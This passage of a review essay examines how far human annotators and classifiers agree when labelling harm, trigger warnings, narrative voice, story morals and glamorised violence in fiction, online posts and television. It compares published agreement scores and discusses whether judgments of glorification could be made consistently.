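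The second is that ambiguous keywords such as "hit" and "occupy" brought in passages unrelated to violence or war, which annotators could easily agree needed no warning. Such passages can raise kappa. Suppose two annotators read 50 relevant passages. Both flag the same 5, each flags 5 more that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 35, so κ is 0.375. If the researchers add 50 irrelevant passages that neither annotator flags, κ rises to 0.44, although the annotators still disagree about the same ten passages. A study of glorification could inflate its kappa in the same way by including many stories that contain no harm.

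### The passages that divided annotators

The passages that all three students flagged tended to be extreme. One consists largely of racial slurs. In another, a woman looks down at the sword through her chest and slowly chokes on her own blood.

Wiegmann and colleagues give several typical reasons for split votes. Fantasy or science fiction settings made harm seem remote. For example, a description of a diseased town whose inhabitants have turned to cannibalism got two votes for the label "death". Some passages mention a harm only in the background, such as a description of a man who now uses a wheelchair, which got one vote for "ableism". Others mix several harms. When a man remembers killing a relative, for instance, the annotator had to decide whether the passage was about violence or death.

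These are mostly disputes about severity and about what belongs in a category, which the previous section called boundary disputes. Differences in the annotators' own sensitivity also played a part. The students could all see that a wheelchair was mentioned, but they disagreed about whether the mention was enough for the category to apply.

The examples also show that a warning label is a poor substitute for a glorification label. All three students wanted an ableism warning for a passage about a woman whose husband divorces her after a stroke leaves her paralysed. The narrator calls her an invalid but sympathises with her, and the passage ends with her determination not to let the disability define her. One student flagged homophobia in a passage where the narrator condemns a practice as torture, compares it to conversion therapy and quotes a slur. Someone who had lived through either experience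 might well want a warning, but neither passage presents the harm as admirable, and the second plainly criticises it. A developer who trained a refusal classifier on these labels to detect glorification would teach it to block stories that take the victim's side.

### Classifier errors on disputed passages

Wiegmann and colleagues then tested whether models could reproduce the students' decisions. They trained five classifiers on the labelled passages and gave six large language models, including GPT-4, the same instructions as the students. Half the passages in each test needed a warning, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most models averaged between 60% and 70% accuracy, and the best average under any test condition was 82%.

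The models made more errors on passages that had divided the students. One type of trained classifier, which had a separate model for each warning, correctly classified 66% of the passages with three votes but only 44% of those with two. The passages that every model got wrong included some with a single vote and some that touched on the topic but that no student thought needed a warning.

These results are from 2024, and the language models tested are far behind current ones. A newer model may be much better at recognising implied harm or fantasy violence. But when two students say yes and one says no, no model can agree with all three, so better models would not remove the error that comes from disagreement between students.

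### Warnings chosen by authors

Software does better when authors supply the labels. In *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues (2023) used AO3's warning "Graphic Depictions of Violence", which the site defines as gory, graphic and explicitly described violence. AO3 requires authors to choose at least one of six options: four warnings, a statement that no warnings apply, and a choice not to say.

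The researchers drew three samples, each with 10,000 stories that carried the violence warning and 10,000 whose authors had said no warnings applied. They evaluated the classifiers with F1, which combines the share of flagged stories that carried the warning with the share of warned stories that the classifiers flagged. A perfect score is 1, and flagging every story in these balanced samples would score about 0.67. The classifiers scored between 0.79 and 0.89.

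The best classifier in each sample relied only on which words and pairs of words appeared anywhere in the story. "Blood" was the strongest sign of violence, followed by words such as "dead", "kill" and "scream", while "kiss" was the strongest sign of its absence. This method is enough to recognise many graphic stories, but it would be of little use for detecting glorification, because a novel that revels in a massacre and one that mourns it would both contain many violent words.

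The F1 of 0.89 also doesn't measure agreement among people, because each story had only one label, from its own author. The samples left out stories whose authors declined to choose a warning, which may include many of the harder cases. *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the research, included tests with four non-violent stories for every violent one, and F1 fell to between 0.585 and 0.686. Performance also drops when software has to choose among many warnings. *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction* (Heineking, 2024), a master's thesis, cites an earlier F1 of 0.52 for a set of 36 author-assigned warnings.

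*Trigger Warnings Are Grounded in a Shared Vocabulary* (Heineking, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different fan fiction authors mean the same thing by warnings for emotional, physical and sexual abuse. Authors choose these warnings without consulting each other. If they broadly share an understanding of abuse, stories with the same warning should share a vocabulary that fits it. The researchers compared the stories with a curated dictionary of abuse-related terms and found that the vocabulary matched. They caution that a word can be common in stories with a warning without being related to it in meaning.

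Heineking's thesis contains an earlier version of these vocabulary tests and reports effect sizes. The tests compared stories tagged for one kind of abuse with stories tagged for other kinds. Between 38% and 55% of the expected words were significantly more common in stories with the matching tag. "Bruise" stood out for physical abuse and "gaslighting" for emotional abuse. But the average difference was small, with expected words typically about 20% more frequent for emotional and sexual abuse and about 9% more frequent for physical abuse.

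"Attack" and "spank" were on the list for physical abuse but were significantly rarer in stories with that tag than in the comparison stories. Authors may not think of a battle or a consensual spanking as abuse, even though each involves one person hitting another. "Abuse" is a thick concept in the sense of the previous section, so an author who uses the tag has made a judgment about the act. Some authors hedged with tags such as "Abuse, I guess".

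Authors can disagree a good deal about which stories need a warning even if the stories they warn about share a vocabulary. Suppose half of all authors warn about a single slap and the other half warn only about repeated beatings. "Bruise" would still be more common in the stories with warnings, and the test would still show a match. The results of Heineking and colleagues are good evidence that authors' warnings aren't arbitrary, but they can't show whether two authors would label the same story alike.

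### Higher agreement with explicit definitions

*TWeddit* (Bandela, Parthasarathy and Garg, 2026) reports the highest agreement scores for written stories. Its dataset contains 5,000 posts from 22 Reddit support forums, where people describe miscarriage, abortion and sexual violence. The researchers call the posts stories, but many are probably true accounts by people seeking advice or comfort, so the scores may have little relevance to fiction.

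Two of the researchers labelled 500 posts themselves. For each of seven categories, they had to say whether the post included any description that fitted a written definition. The definitions are fairly concrete. "Aggression", for instance, covers hitting, slapping, choking, restraining or throwing objects, with clear evidence of physical harm, and verbal aggression alone doesn't count. Agreement (κ) in three reported rounds was:

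| Category | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Abuse | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Medical detail | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Mental health | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Aggression | Too few posts | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Most of these figures meet Krippendorff's stricter standard of 0.80, and nearly all are above 0.67. Agreement was generally highest on the most factual categories, such as whether a post mentions pregnancy. It was lower on mental health, where annotators had to recognise emotional distress, but still far higher than any figure in the fan fiction study.

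The concrete definitions may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also differ in other ways. The Reddit annotators were colleagues working on the same project, and they settled their disagreements after each round. The fan fiction annotators were students who had to imagine a stranger's reaction. The Reddit posts also came from forums devoted to the topics in question. The scores in the table don't cover most of the Reddit dataset, because GPT-4o-mini, a language model, labelled the other 4,500 posts. The researchers reviewed the labels it was least certain of.

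Labels from one of these projects may not carry over to another. Bandela and colleagues tested a classifier that other researchers had trained on fan fiction authors' warnings. It used the same seven broad categories, but its F1 on the Reddit posts, averaged across categories, was 0.37, while the best model trained on the Reddit labels reached 0.76. Bandela and colleagues attribute the difference to the language of the two kinds of story. A difference in standards could also have contributed. Under the Reddit definitions, crying or sadness is enough for the mental health label, which applies to 3,553 of the 5,000 posts. Few fan fiction authors would add a warning because a character cries. The fan fiction classifier's main problem was missing labels, which fits this explanation.

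People can also agree very closely when they have to judge little more than whether violence is visible. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), one annotator decided whether each of 97 video clips called for review, and these decisions agreed with the clips' existing violence labels at a κ of 0.95. A second annotator judged 48 clips and matched the labels on all of them. The two annotators differed on only one clip, which shows motorcycles surrounding a car.

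### When advocacy looks like harm

*Content Hidden Behind Execution* (Si, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the difference between showing a harm and opposing it. The study examined 500 public projects on Scratch, a programming website where young people publish interactive games and animations, to find out what a pupil might run into while playing them. The researchers chose projects likely to contain sensitive material, using search terms such as "shooter", "scary maze" and "stop bullying".

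A language model drafted the labels from screenshots, project descriptions and a record of what happened when the project ran. The lead researcher checked samples of the drafts and found systematic mistakes, such as labelling projects that campaigned against bullying as harassment. Such projects mention insults and cruelty, so a reviewer who responds to the subject can easily miss the message. Si and colleagues don't report how often the model made this mistake.

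Their rules avoided any judgment about attitude by counting a project as harassment only if it targeted an identifiable user, creator or group. Annotators had to go by observable evidence instead of guessing at the creator's intentions. The rules put campaigns against bullying in a category for political and social themes.

This test works well for harassment, because a project that insults a real classmate has a target, unlike a poster against bullying. It wouldn't work for glorification, because a story that admires a school bully need not target anyone real and would pass along with a story that condemns him. An annotator can separate those two stories only by judging how each presents the bully.

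The study has no agreement score to compare with the others. The lead researcher wrote the rules and made the final decisions on the cases flagged for review. Si and colleagues leave independent labelling by two people to future work. The model made the mistake about advocacy, so this isn't evidence that human readers confuse the two.

### Stories written by AI

Research on AI-written stories has so far focused on quality and structure, and readers often disagree even about those. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of stories for psychological depth. They were unanimous about one pair and split four to three over another. Agreement across the study was low, and the annotators' comments suggest they applied different criteria. On the pair that split them, one comment was about how a character's actions revealed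 mental turmoil, and another was about the size of the secret the story set up.

*Spoiler Alert* (2026), a paper on tension in AI storytelling, reports a κ of 0.395 among its human annotators. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three people judged the structure of stories without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Their agreement was only fair to moderate, and they often differed even on whether a story opens in a settled state or in the middle of a disruption.

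*Words Like Knives* (2025) deals more directly with harm. Its annotators read simulated conversations between people in conflict, along with a backstory about the relationship, and rated how problematic each turn was. Agreement (α) was 0.44 when the backstory was negative and 0.34 when it was positive. The annotators were judging what the characters said to each other, not whether the work approved of it. Even on this narrower question, agreement was close to that for fan fiction warnings.

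### Would agreement on glorification be lower?

Annotators would probably agree less on whether a story glorifies a harm than on whether the harm is present. They can show that a harm is present by pointing to a word or an event, and they have reached agreement scores of 0.8 and above when given concrete definitions. To judge glorification, they must also interpret the work's attitude to the harm, where they can disagree in all the ways described in the previous section.

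The German TikTok study in the first section supports this best, because its annotators answered several questions about the same kind of material and agreed much more on a post's subject than on its attitude. The Reddit and fan fiction studies are also consistent with this, but they differ in their texts, annotators and procedures, so they can't show how much of the gap in agreement comes from the question asked.

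It is much less clear that agreement on glorification would be lower than the 0.35 for fan fiction warnings. Whether a passage needs a warning depends on how sensitive the imagined reader is, and annotators had to decide much of that for themselves. Glorification is at least a property of the work, so a horror fan and someone who can't stand blood might disagree about whether a murder scene needs a warning but agree that the story presents the murderer as a monster.

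Agreement would also depend heavily on which stories were chosen. In many stories, the attitude towards harm is obvious. Annotators might agree almost perfectly on a mixture of recruitment propaganda and cautionary tales, but do little better than chance on a set of novels like *Madame Bovary*. No one has measured how common the difficult cases are in ordinary fiction, or in the stories that people ask AI systems to write.

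A fair test of glorification would also need longer texts, perhaps whole stories. Five sentences are usually enough to show that someone dies, but a story's attitude may depend on its ending. The Wattpad ratings suggest a problem with longer texts: annotators may lose concentration over a thousand words and disagree for reasons unrelated to how they interpret the story.

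## Annotation studies of who speaks and what a story means

Whether a work endorses a harm depends partly on whose opinion the reader takes a sentence to express. Suppose someone retold the bank robber's story from the first section in the third person and included these lines:

> He counted the money twice. No bank ever missed what a polite man took from it.

The second sentence may be the robber's thought, written in free indirect style. In that case a character approves of the robbery, but the work may not. The sentence may instead be the narrator's remark, and the work may not endorse that either, since authors sometimes invent narrators to make fun of them. Or a reader may take it as the author's point about real banks, and for that reader the work comes close to endorsing theft.

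Researchers have measured how much readers agree on who is speaking, on whether a narrator is reliable and, less directly, on what lesson a story teaches. They did not ask whether a story approves of harm, but readers may rely on each of these judgments when they decide whether a story glorifies it.

### Finding the opinions in a story

The most detailed work on who is speaking comes from literary scholars and digital humanities researchers at the University of Göttingen. For their main experiment, they annotated the openings of ten works of German fiction from 1650 to 1950, usually about 200 sentences each. They concentrated on reflective passages, where the plot pauses and someone offers a thought about the story or the world. In Goethe's *Elective Affinities*, for example, the beautiful Ottilie arrives at a country house, and a remark follows that beauty is a welcome guest everywhere.

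The annotators were six students of German literature with six months to a year of practice on the project. They first marked three signs of a reflective passage, with two annotators looking for each sign in each text.

| Sign | What the annotators looked for | Average κ |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | A statement about a whole class of people, things or times | 0.69 |
| Comment | A pause in which someone interprets events, expresses an attitude or discusses the storytelling | 0.47 |
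| Non-fictional speech | A passage that suggests a claim about the real world | 0.70 |

Annotators' agreement on generalisations and non-fictional speech just passes Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67, but their agreement on comments falls well short. Comments are the sign closest to glorification because they include expressions of approval and disapproval.

Weimer, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *The (In-)Consistency of Literary Concepts*, examined comments more closely in a larger set of 19 texts from the same project. Annotators agreed well on comments about the storytelling itself (κ of 0.71), less on comments that express an attitude (0.44) and least on comments that interpret events (0.26). Merging attitude and interpretation into one category raised κ to 0.49. Annotators sometimes agreed that a passage belonged to one of these two categories but disagreed about which.

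The attitude category simplifies the narrative theorist Seymour Chatman's category of "judgment", which covers comments that rest on the narrator's norms and values. Weimer and colleagues found this criterion too vague for their annotators, so they asked about any attitude the speaker expresses towards anything in the story. They also left out irony and unreliable narrators because these are complex. A study of glorification couldn't make either simplification, since it would be asking about values and would need to include stories whose narrators the reader isn't meant to trust.

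Agreement also varied widely between texts, from a κ of 0.83 for the opening of Robert Musil's *The Man Without Qualities* to 0.08 for the opening of Heinrich von Kleist's *Michael Kohlhaas*. The annotators were only locating and classifying comments, and Kleist's opening contains few of them, which tends to lower κ. The low score therefore doesn't show that readers disagree about Kohlhaas, a horse dealer who burns and kills in pursuit of justice, though the novella would be a good test of whether readers agree about glorification.

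### Six readers decide who is speaking

To study attribution separately, the Göttingen researchers needed everyone to work on the same passages, so two of them reviewed the first round of annotations for the ten texts and settled on one version. All six students then attributed each clause in the marked passages to a character, the narrator, the author or some combination. The labelling was descriptive, in the sense used in the first section. The guidelines explained how to record an interpretation but not how to reach one, and the researchers deliberately produced no answer key.

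In the data later used to train a classifier, the students on average attributed 61% of the clauses to the narrator, 46% to a character and 20% to the author. The shares add up to more than 100% because a clause could have several speakers.

*Reflexive Passagen und ihre Attribution*, a 2022 conference poster from the project by Varachkina, Barth and colleagues, gives examples of how the students divided. When a first-person narrator by Karl May stated his own opinion, all six attributed it to the narrator alone. Three attributed a line in *Elective Affinities*, to the effect that prompt help is what people in the country miss most, to a character alone, while the other three suspected that Goethe was speaking too. Four attributed a remark in Theodor Fontane about the sober style of almost everything from the reign of Prussia's "Soldier King" to the narrator alone, and two suspected the author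 as well.

These remarks are harmless, but the split over Goethe's line is the one that matters for glorification. If a character in the same position had said that a thief does no real harm, three readers would have taken the remark as only the character's opinion, and three might have taken it as the author's too.

The poster reports agreement in two ways, and its figures for attribution are easy to misread.

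| Question | κ, separate labels | κ, binary | α, separate labels | α, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Non-fictional speech | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Generalisation | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Attribution | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Agreement on who is speaking is measured by the attribution κ and α for separate labels, 0.46 and 0.43, and almost certainly not by the binary κ of 0.89. Weimer and colleagues explain that, for comments, "binary" means treating all the sub-labels as one. If the poster uses the word in the same way, binary agreement on attribution shows only that two annotators both credited a clause to someone, which they would nearly always do because they had received the passages in advance. The binary κ and α for attribution also differ widely, at 0.89 and 0.43, though the two are almost identical in the other rows. The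 poster doesn't explain why.

Agreement was higher in the main experiment, where α between pairs of students ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 and averaged about 0.65. The researchers gave partial credit for overlapping answers, so "narrator" and "narrator and author" counted as a partial match. This may explain much of the difference from the poster. Partial credit is reasonable for a general study of attribution, but it would be misleading for glorification, because the dispute may depend entirely on whether the author shares the narrator's view.

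### Do attributions follow readers' beliefs?

The students differed greatly in how often they attributed clauses to the author. In one batch of 100 clauses, two students attributed 24% and 20% to the author, while in another batch, two other students attributed 2% and 4%. The researchers had assigned clauses to batches at random, so the gap is too large to be explained by chance differences between the batches.

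The researchers suspected that such differences come from people's beliefs about literature. Each student answered 94 questions on a five-point scale, about reading habits and about how authors, narrators and characters are related. The researchers calculated how strongly the answers to each question correlated with students' use of the three labels across 18 batches of clauses. The "author" label had by far the strongest correlations. The table gives the four strongest correlations and a weaker one that bears on moral reading.

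| Statement in the questionnaire, paraphrased | Correlation with crediting the author |
|---|---|
| I usually look for an author's characteristic themes | 0.89 |
| I lose track of time when I read | 0.83 |
| I try to put myself in the role of characters, as an actor would | 0.82 |
| I could sometimes draw a map of the places in a story | −0.79 |
| Literature often emphasises things that make a moral point | 0.63 |

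It makes sense that readers who look for an author's themes would hear the author more often. The researchers say they see no straightforward connection between losing track of time and hearing the author.

Six people are far too few to support correlations like these. The calculation used 108 combinations of student and batch, but each student's answers were the same in all 18 batches, so there were only six independent sets of answers. With six people, two unrelated measures will correlate at 0.81 or more, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty. Testing dozens of questions against three labels should therefore produce several strong correlations by chance.

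One student also strongly affected the results, giving the single highest or lowest answer to eight of the ten questions with the strongest correlations. When the researchers left this student out, only three of those ten questions stayed in the top ten. The correlations for the questions about an author's themes and about acting out characters' roles held when any one student was left out. None of the averages for groups of related questions correlated strongly with any label, which is a reason to doubt that the questionnaire measured broad beliefs about literature.

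### A classifier that imitates individual readers

There is better evidence that the students' differences were consistent. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each student's attributions and tested it on unseen clauses. Each classifier matched its own student on 86% to 88% of yes/no decisions about the labels. It matched the other students on 72% to 86%, and did best on those who tended to agree with its own student. Careless or random choices would not have produced this pattern.

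They also trained one classifier on all six students' labels. It reached 88% accuracy when given a code identifying the student whose labels it was predicting, and 84% without one. Always predicting the most common answer would have been right 65% of the time. Most of what the classifier learned therefore applied to all the students, and identifying the student improved accuracy a little.

Knowing the reader's beliefs added less. In a final test, the researchers trained the classifier on five students and had it predict the sixth. Accuracy averaged 81% both with no information about the new student and with the full questionnaire. Using only the ten most informative questions raised it to 82%, but the researchers had used the new student's data to choose those questions. When they chose the questions without that data, the advantage disappeared.

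The experiment gives good evidence that trained readers have stable habits of attribution, but only suggestive evidence that these habits follow their beliefs about literature. The researchers did not attempt a deeper analysis with so few annotators, and planned to recruit ordinary readers next.

### Unreliable narrators

Agreement is much higher in the one study that measured it for unreliable narrators. Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, recruited ten people with degrees or degree-level training in English literature. They annotated 817 short first-person texts, at least two people to each. Of these, 499 were snippets of fiction and the rest were blog posts, Reddit posts and hotel reviews. Each annotator answered three questions:

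- Does the narrator show verbal signs of uncertainty, such as hedging, digressions or admitted gaps in memory? (κ of 0.75)
- Does another character contradict the narrator, or does the narrator recall past unreliable behaviour without having changed? (0.71)
- Does the narrator fit one of four unreliable types: the naïf, the madman, the clown or the pícaro, a cunning rogue who justifies his own conduct? (0.73)

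These scores, all above 0.67, measure agreement before the annotators discussed their differences. They cover all the kinds of text together, so agreement on the fiction alone could be higher or lower.

Much of the success comes from the questions annotators were asked. Brei and colleagues point out that Booth's definition of unreliability, which depends on the implied author's values, is vague, and they replaced it with lists of features that annotators could look for. These lists leave out the implied author's values. The bank robber is proud of his cunning and explains away the cashier's tears, so two annotators could easily agree that he is a pícaro and still disagree about whether the passage glorifies him.

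The study also excluded narrators who lie deliberately, and its fiction snippets averaged under 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Some narrators were still hard to classify. Annotators usually settled a disagreement about a simple text in about two minutes, but one about a very complicated narrator could take 15 to 20 minutes.

### The moral of a story

A reader who thinks a story's lesson is "crime pays" is close to saying that the story endorses crime. Researchers have begun to accept that readers can legitimately draw different morals from the same story. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) studies morals across languages and compares language models' answers with the range of lessons human readers draw, rather than with a single correct answer.

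Even fables, which should be the easiest case because they were written to teach a lesson, can be ambiguous. *MORABLES* (2025) tests whether language models can choose a fable's moral from a set of options. Five annotators with graduate-level education checked the options, and 152 fables needed at least one replaced. The annotators still found some fables ambiguous. The researchers also rewrote morals that reflected outdated values, so the "correct" answers depended partly on what a modern reader could accept.

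Agreement may depend on how close the readers are to each other. In *Can Machines Resonate with Humans?* (2024), a study of how people and models rate the similarity of stories, people with closer personal relationships agreed more on what the stories meant, especially on subtle and abstract points. Judgments about morals and empathy were particularly subjective. High agreement between colleagues, as in the Reddit study in the previous section, may therefore overstate how much strangers would agree.

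In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) studied readers' responses on a larger scale by having a language model, GPT-4o, predict how members of a Reddit community would respond to stories posted there. The predictions covered ten kinds of response, including the moral readers would draw, their judgment of the characters and their support for the author's opinion. They then trained a smaller model to make similar predictions.

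They checked the predictions by asking American adults to rate each one on a four-point scale from implausible to very likely. They kept 4,239 ratings from 278 people for GPT-4o and 1,665 from 104 people for the smaller model. For both models, raters judged the prediction plausible in at least 94% of ratings, and somewhat or very likely in at least 78%.

Participants judged whether "many readers" in the community would draw a moral, not whether they would draw it themselves, and one person can find two conflicting morals plausible. These percentages therefore don't measure how far readers agree on a moral. This matters in one case from the error analysis. Someone had drilled holes in a park slide to stop water collecting on it, and the town had closed the park and paid for a new slide. Readers disagreed about whether the person was justified, but the model predicted that they would all think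 the town had overreacted.

Mire and colleagues also sorted the predicted morals into categories based on values such as power, tradition and pleasure. The instructions were to choose a category if the value was relevant to the theme, even if the text didn't fully endorse it. The categories therefore don't show which side a story takes, and a story that admires a ruthless boss and one that condemns him could both count as being about power. The researchers also removed posts that software had flagged as toxic or sexually explicit, which probably included many of the stories most likely to raise the question of glorification.

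### Strict readers and missing facts

Readers can differ consistently even on whether a text contains a story. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) gave seven students 620 posts and comments from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, and asked whether each contained a story. The students had shared definitions and a short training session, but their agreement was only κ = 0.40.

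Nabhani and colleagues then sorted the students by how often they agreed with each other, producing two groups with κ of 0.50 and 0.61. Some increase was inevitable, because each group consisted of people who already agreed. In a more convincing test, the researchers split the texts at random into two halves, ranked the students on each half by how readily they called something a story, and found exactly the same ranking. The students were applying stable standards, but the test doesn't show that the two groups had different ideas of what a story is, because the students may have differed only in strictness.

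Readers also disagree when a text leaves something out and they fill the gap differently. In an example from *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, the study of story structure from the previous section, a man called Evan goes to buy a bicycle but forgets his money, then looks around the shop for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave the story the top rating for logic. One explained that Evan had forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his usual pocket money. The third gave it the lowest rating, because a man with no money can't afford anything.

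The researchers describe such readings as different but valid. Across 200 short stories, the three annotators' averaged ratings for logic had a reliability of 0.36. The figure for a single annotator is lower, about 0.16, because averaging hides some of the disagreement. Readers who disagree this much about whether a few sentences make sense may also fill gaps differently when a story doesn't say what became of a victim or whether a criminal felt remorse.

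### From the speaker to the work's approval

The Göttingen experiment shows that trained readers of the same passage often disagree about whether the author endorses an opinion in it. Readers often have to decide this when judging whether fiction glorifies harm, but nobody has measured how much it affects their final judgment.

Readers who often attribute a character's opinions to the author might see endorsement more often, or they might think harder about what the author is doing and notice more irony. Readers could also agree about glorification more often than they agree about who is speaking. For example, one reader might hear the author praising a robbery, while another hears only the narrator but thinks the work gives no reason to distrust him. Both would say that the story glorifies the robbery.

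A direct test would use passages in which someone speaks approvingly of a harm, and ask each reader who holds that opinion and, separately, whether the work supports it. If readers agreed on who holds the opinion but still disagreed on whether the work supports it, better training in narrative technique would do little to make a rule against glorification more consistent.

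## Trained coders of film and television

Researchers have been coding violence on film and television in context since the 1960s. They use content analysis, in which trained coders (media researchers' term for annotators) watch a sample of material and record what they see under fixed rules. The coders answer narrow questions, such as whether anyone punishes the attacker or whether the victim shows pain, and seldom have to say whether a film glamorises violence. The researchers combine the answers afterwards.

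Trained coding is a form of prescriptive labelling in which coders record features from a checklist instead of judging whether a work glamorises harm. Coders often agree closely on the features. But the researchers decide which features amount to glamorisation, and agreement among coders does not test that decision.

### From "glamorised" to a list of features

In December 1992 the US television networks issued 15 guidelines on violence. The Daily Bruin (1996) reported that the guidelines banned scenes that glamorised violence. To count such scenes, researchers need a definition that coders can apply.

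George Gerbner of the University of Pennsylvania had done much of the groundwork in the late 1960s, when he analysed television violence for a presidential commission (Center for the Digital Future, 1997). His team counted violent programmes and recorded who attacked whom and what followed. They found that heroes were as violent as villains but did not suffer for it. The commission's media task force concluded that television showed violence as a useful way to solve problems, and critics replied that its claims went beyond the data. Television professionals interviewed for a later government report insisted that they portrayed violence as immoral except when used in self-defence or by the police.

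The largest project of this kind was the National Television Violence Study of the 1990s, which the US cable industry funded. Dale Kunkel, one of its leaders, explained its terms to a Senate committee in *The Effects of Television Violence on Children* (Kunkel, 2007). Violence is "glamorized" when attractive role models commit it, often with justification, and feel no remorse and face no criticism or penalty. It is "sanitized" when the programme does not show realistic harm to the victims.

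### How the coders worked

Hwang (2001), in *Violence on American Television*, a master's thesis that reanalyses the study's third year, describes the procedure. Coders looked for physical force, or a credible threat of it, intended to harm a living being. They then answered questions at three levels:

- **The interaction:** one attacker, one type of act and one target. Is the attacker good, bad, both or neither? Is the act justified? How much pain does the target show?
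- **The scene:** does anyone praise, pay, condemn or arrest the attacker? Is there humour or gore?
- **The whole programme:** does it show lasting harm? Does it have an anti-violence theme?

Under these rules, a coder would record the bank robber's story from the first section as one interaction, a threat with a gun, with personal gain as the motive. The coder would also record humour and a material reward but no punishment. The cashier's tears wouldn't count as pain because the codebook defines pain as physical suffering. The two annotators who disagreed about whether the passage glorifies robbery could fill in this part of the form identically.

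The 56 coders were undergraduates. Each had about 40 hours of classroom instruction and 20 hours of laboratory practice, far more training than the annotators had in most of the story studies. The researchers tested reliability on 20 programmes, and the table gives the median for the measures closest to glamorisation.

| Measure | Options | Median reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is good or bad | 4 | 0.74 |
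| Violence is justified | 2 | 0.91 |
| Pain shown | 4 | 0.70 |
| Physical harm shown | 4 | 0.76 |
| Others praise the attacker | 2 | 0.98 |
| Others condemn the attacker | 2 | 0.93 |
| Humour | 2 | 0.90 |
| Lasting harm across the programme | 3 | 0.75 |
| Anti-violence theme | 2 | 1.00 |

All of these figures pass Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.67, but Hwang doesn't say which coefficient the researchers used, so they may not be comparable with the κ and α scores in earlier sections. The figures also leave out disagreement about where one violent interaction ends and the next begins. In the typical test programme, only 68% of coders came within 20% of the most common count of interactions.

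The score for justification gives the most reason to think that people can agree about endorsement. Coders judged whether the programme portrayed an act as "morally correct" or "just" given the plot, which is close to judging whether it endorses that act. Although this question is about attitude, coders agreed on it more than on visible pain. Part of the gap may be because they chose among four levels of pain but only two answers on justification.

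Television convention probably made the question easier too. Coders judged 64% of the violence by good characters justified, but only 5% of the violence by bad ones. When a hero shoots a kidnapper, hardly anyone can miss that the programme is meant to approve. Readers of a novel like *Madame Bovary* have much less to go on. A programme can also present one killing as justified while casting doubt on the way of life that led to it.

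The median agreement of 1.00 for anti-violence themes is weak evidence that coders would recognise such a theme. It means that they agreed fully on more than half the test programmes. In the study's first year only 4% of violent programmes had an anti-violence theme, so a typical set of 20 would contain about one. The coders could therefore have reached that median by agreeing that ordinary action shows have no such theme.

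### What counted as glamorised

About 60% of the roughly 10,000 programmes in the full study contained violence. According to Kunkel, attractive characters committed more than a third of the violence, and more than two-thirds of their violence showed no sign of punishment. *UCSB Researchers Help Change the Way Television Violence is Viewed*, a UCSB Department of Communication newsletter on the first year's results, reports that attackers went unpunished in 73% of violent scenes. By the end of the programme, bad characters had met some punishment 62% of the time and good characters only 15%. The final report singled out cartoons. Education Week (1998) reported that many of them combined an attractive attacker, apparent justification, no punishment and little harm to the victim.

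The checklist improved on counting violent acts. The researchers classed the gang film *South Central* as anti-violent because of the context of its many violent acts, whereas a simple count would have ranked it among the most violent.

But "attractive" here means morally good. Coders recorded whether each character was good, bad or both, and the researchers counted those who were both as good. The character measures in Hwang's account include no rating of looks or charm, so a handsome, witty murderer with no redeeming qualities would not count as attractive.

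Kunkel's definition of "glamorized" also covers much violence that many viewers would defend. Good characters acted to protect life in 57% of their violent interactions. Suppose a police officer shoots a gunman to save a hostage, and nobody criticises her for it. The shooting fits the definition because she is a good character, her violence is justified and she goes unpunished. Most viewers would agree that the programme approves of the shooting, but many would think it right to approve. The checklist leaves out the disapproval that "glorify" carries in ordinary use, which makes the term easier to code but changes what it covers. The television professionals who defended their heroes could have done so while accepting all of Gerbner's observations.

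This matters less for the study's own purpose. The study coded features that earlier experiments had linked to viewers learning or imitating aggression. A child may copy a shooting by a hero more readily than one by a villain, whether or not the hero was right. The results therefore concern risk to viewers, and "glamorized" is a label for some of the features thought to raise that risk.

A rival study from the same period seemed much less critical. *TV Networks' Handling of Violence Praised by Study* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles had found the four main networks generally responsible in how they portrayed violence. They too judged context, but they concentrated on the broadcast networks, which paid for the research, while the cable-funded study covered 23 broadcast and cable channels. Because the studies covered different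 ranges of channels, comparing their findings can't show how much two teams would disagree about the same programme.

### A checklist for suicide scenes

Netflix's *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 series about a teenage girl's suicide, set off a public argument about whether it glamorised suicide. *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media* examined 71 newspaper articles on the series. Glorification of suicide was a theme in 57 of them and raising awareness of prevention was a theme in 39, so at least 25 contained both. An article could report the claim that the series glorified suicide without accepting it, so these figures don't measure readers' verdicts.

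The debate over the series helped prompt French researchers to develop MoVIES, a checklist for scenes in which a character attempts or dies by suicide. *Construction and Validation of an Analytical Grid about Video Representations of Suicide* (2019) describes its 41 yes-or-no items. Twenty-seven concern form, such as music, camera angles and scene length. The other 14 concern content and adapt the World Health Organization's advice to journalists. The "yes" answers add up to a risk score, with the scoring reversed for protective features such as information about where to get help.

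Two of the investigators separately coded scenes from 19 films, then discussed and clarified the items whose κ was below 0.6. They tested the grid on another 30 scenes. The final κ was above 0.60 for 36 of the 41 items and above 0.80 for 27, and the raters agreed perfectly on ten. The table shows a selection of the items, with the wording shortened.

| Item | κ |
|---|---|
| Music is present | 1.00 |
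| The film shows people in mourning | 0.95 |
| The suicide is presented in a trivial way | 0.91 |
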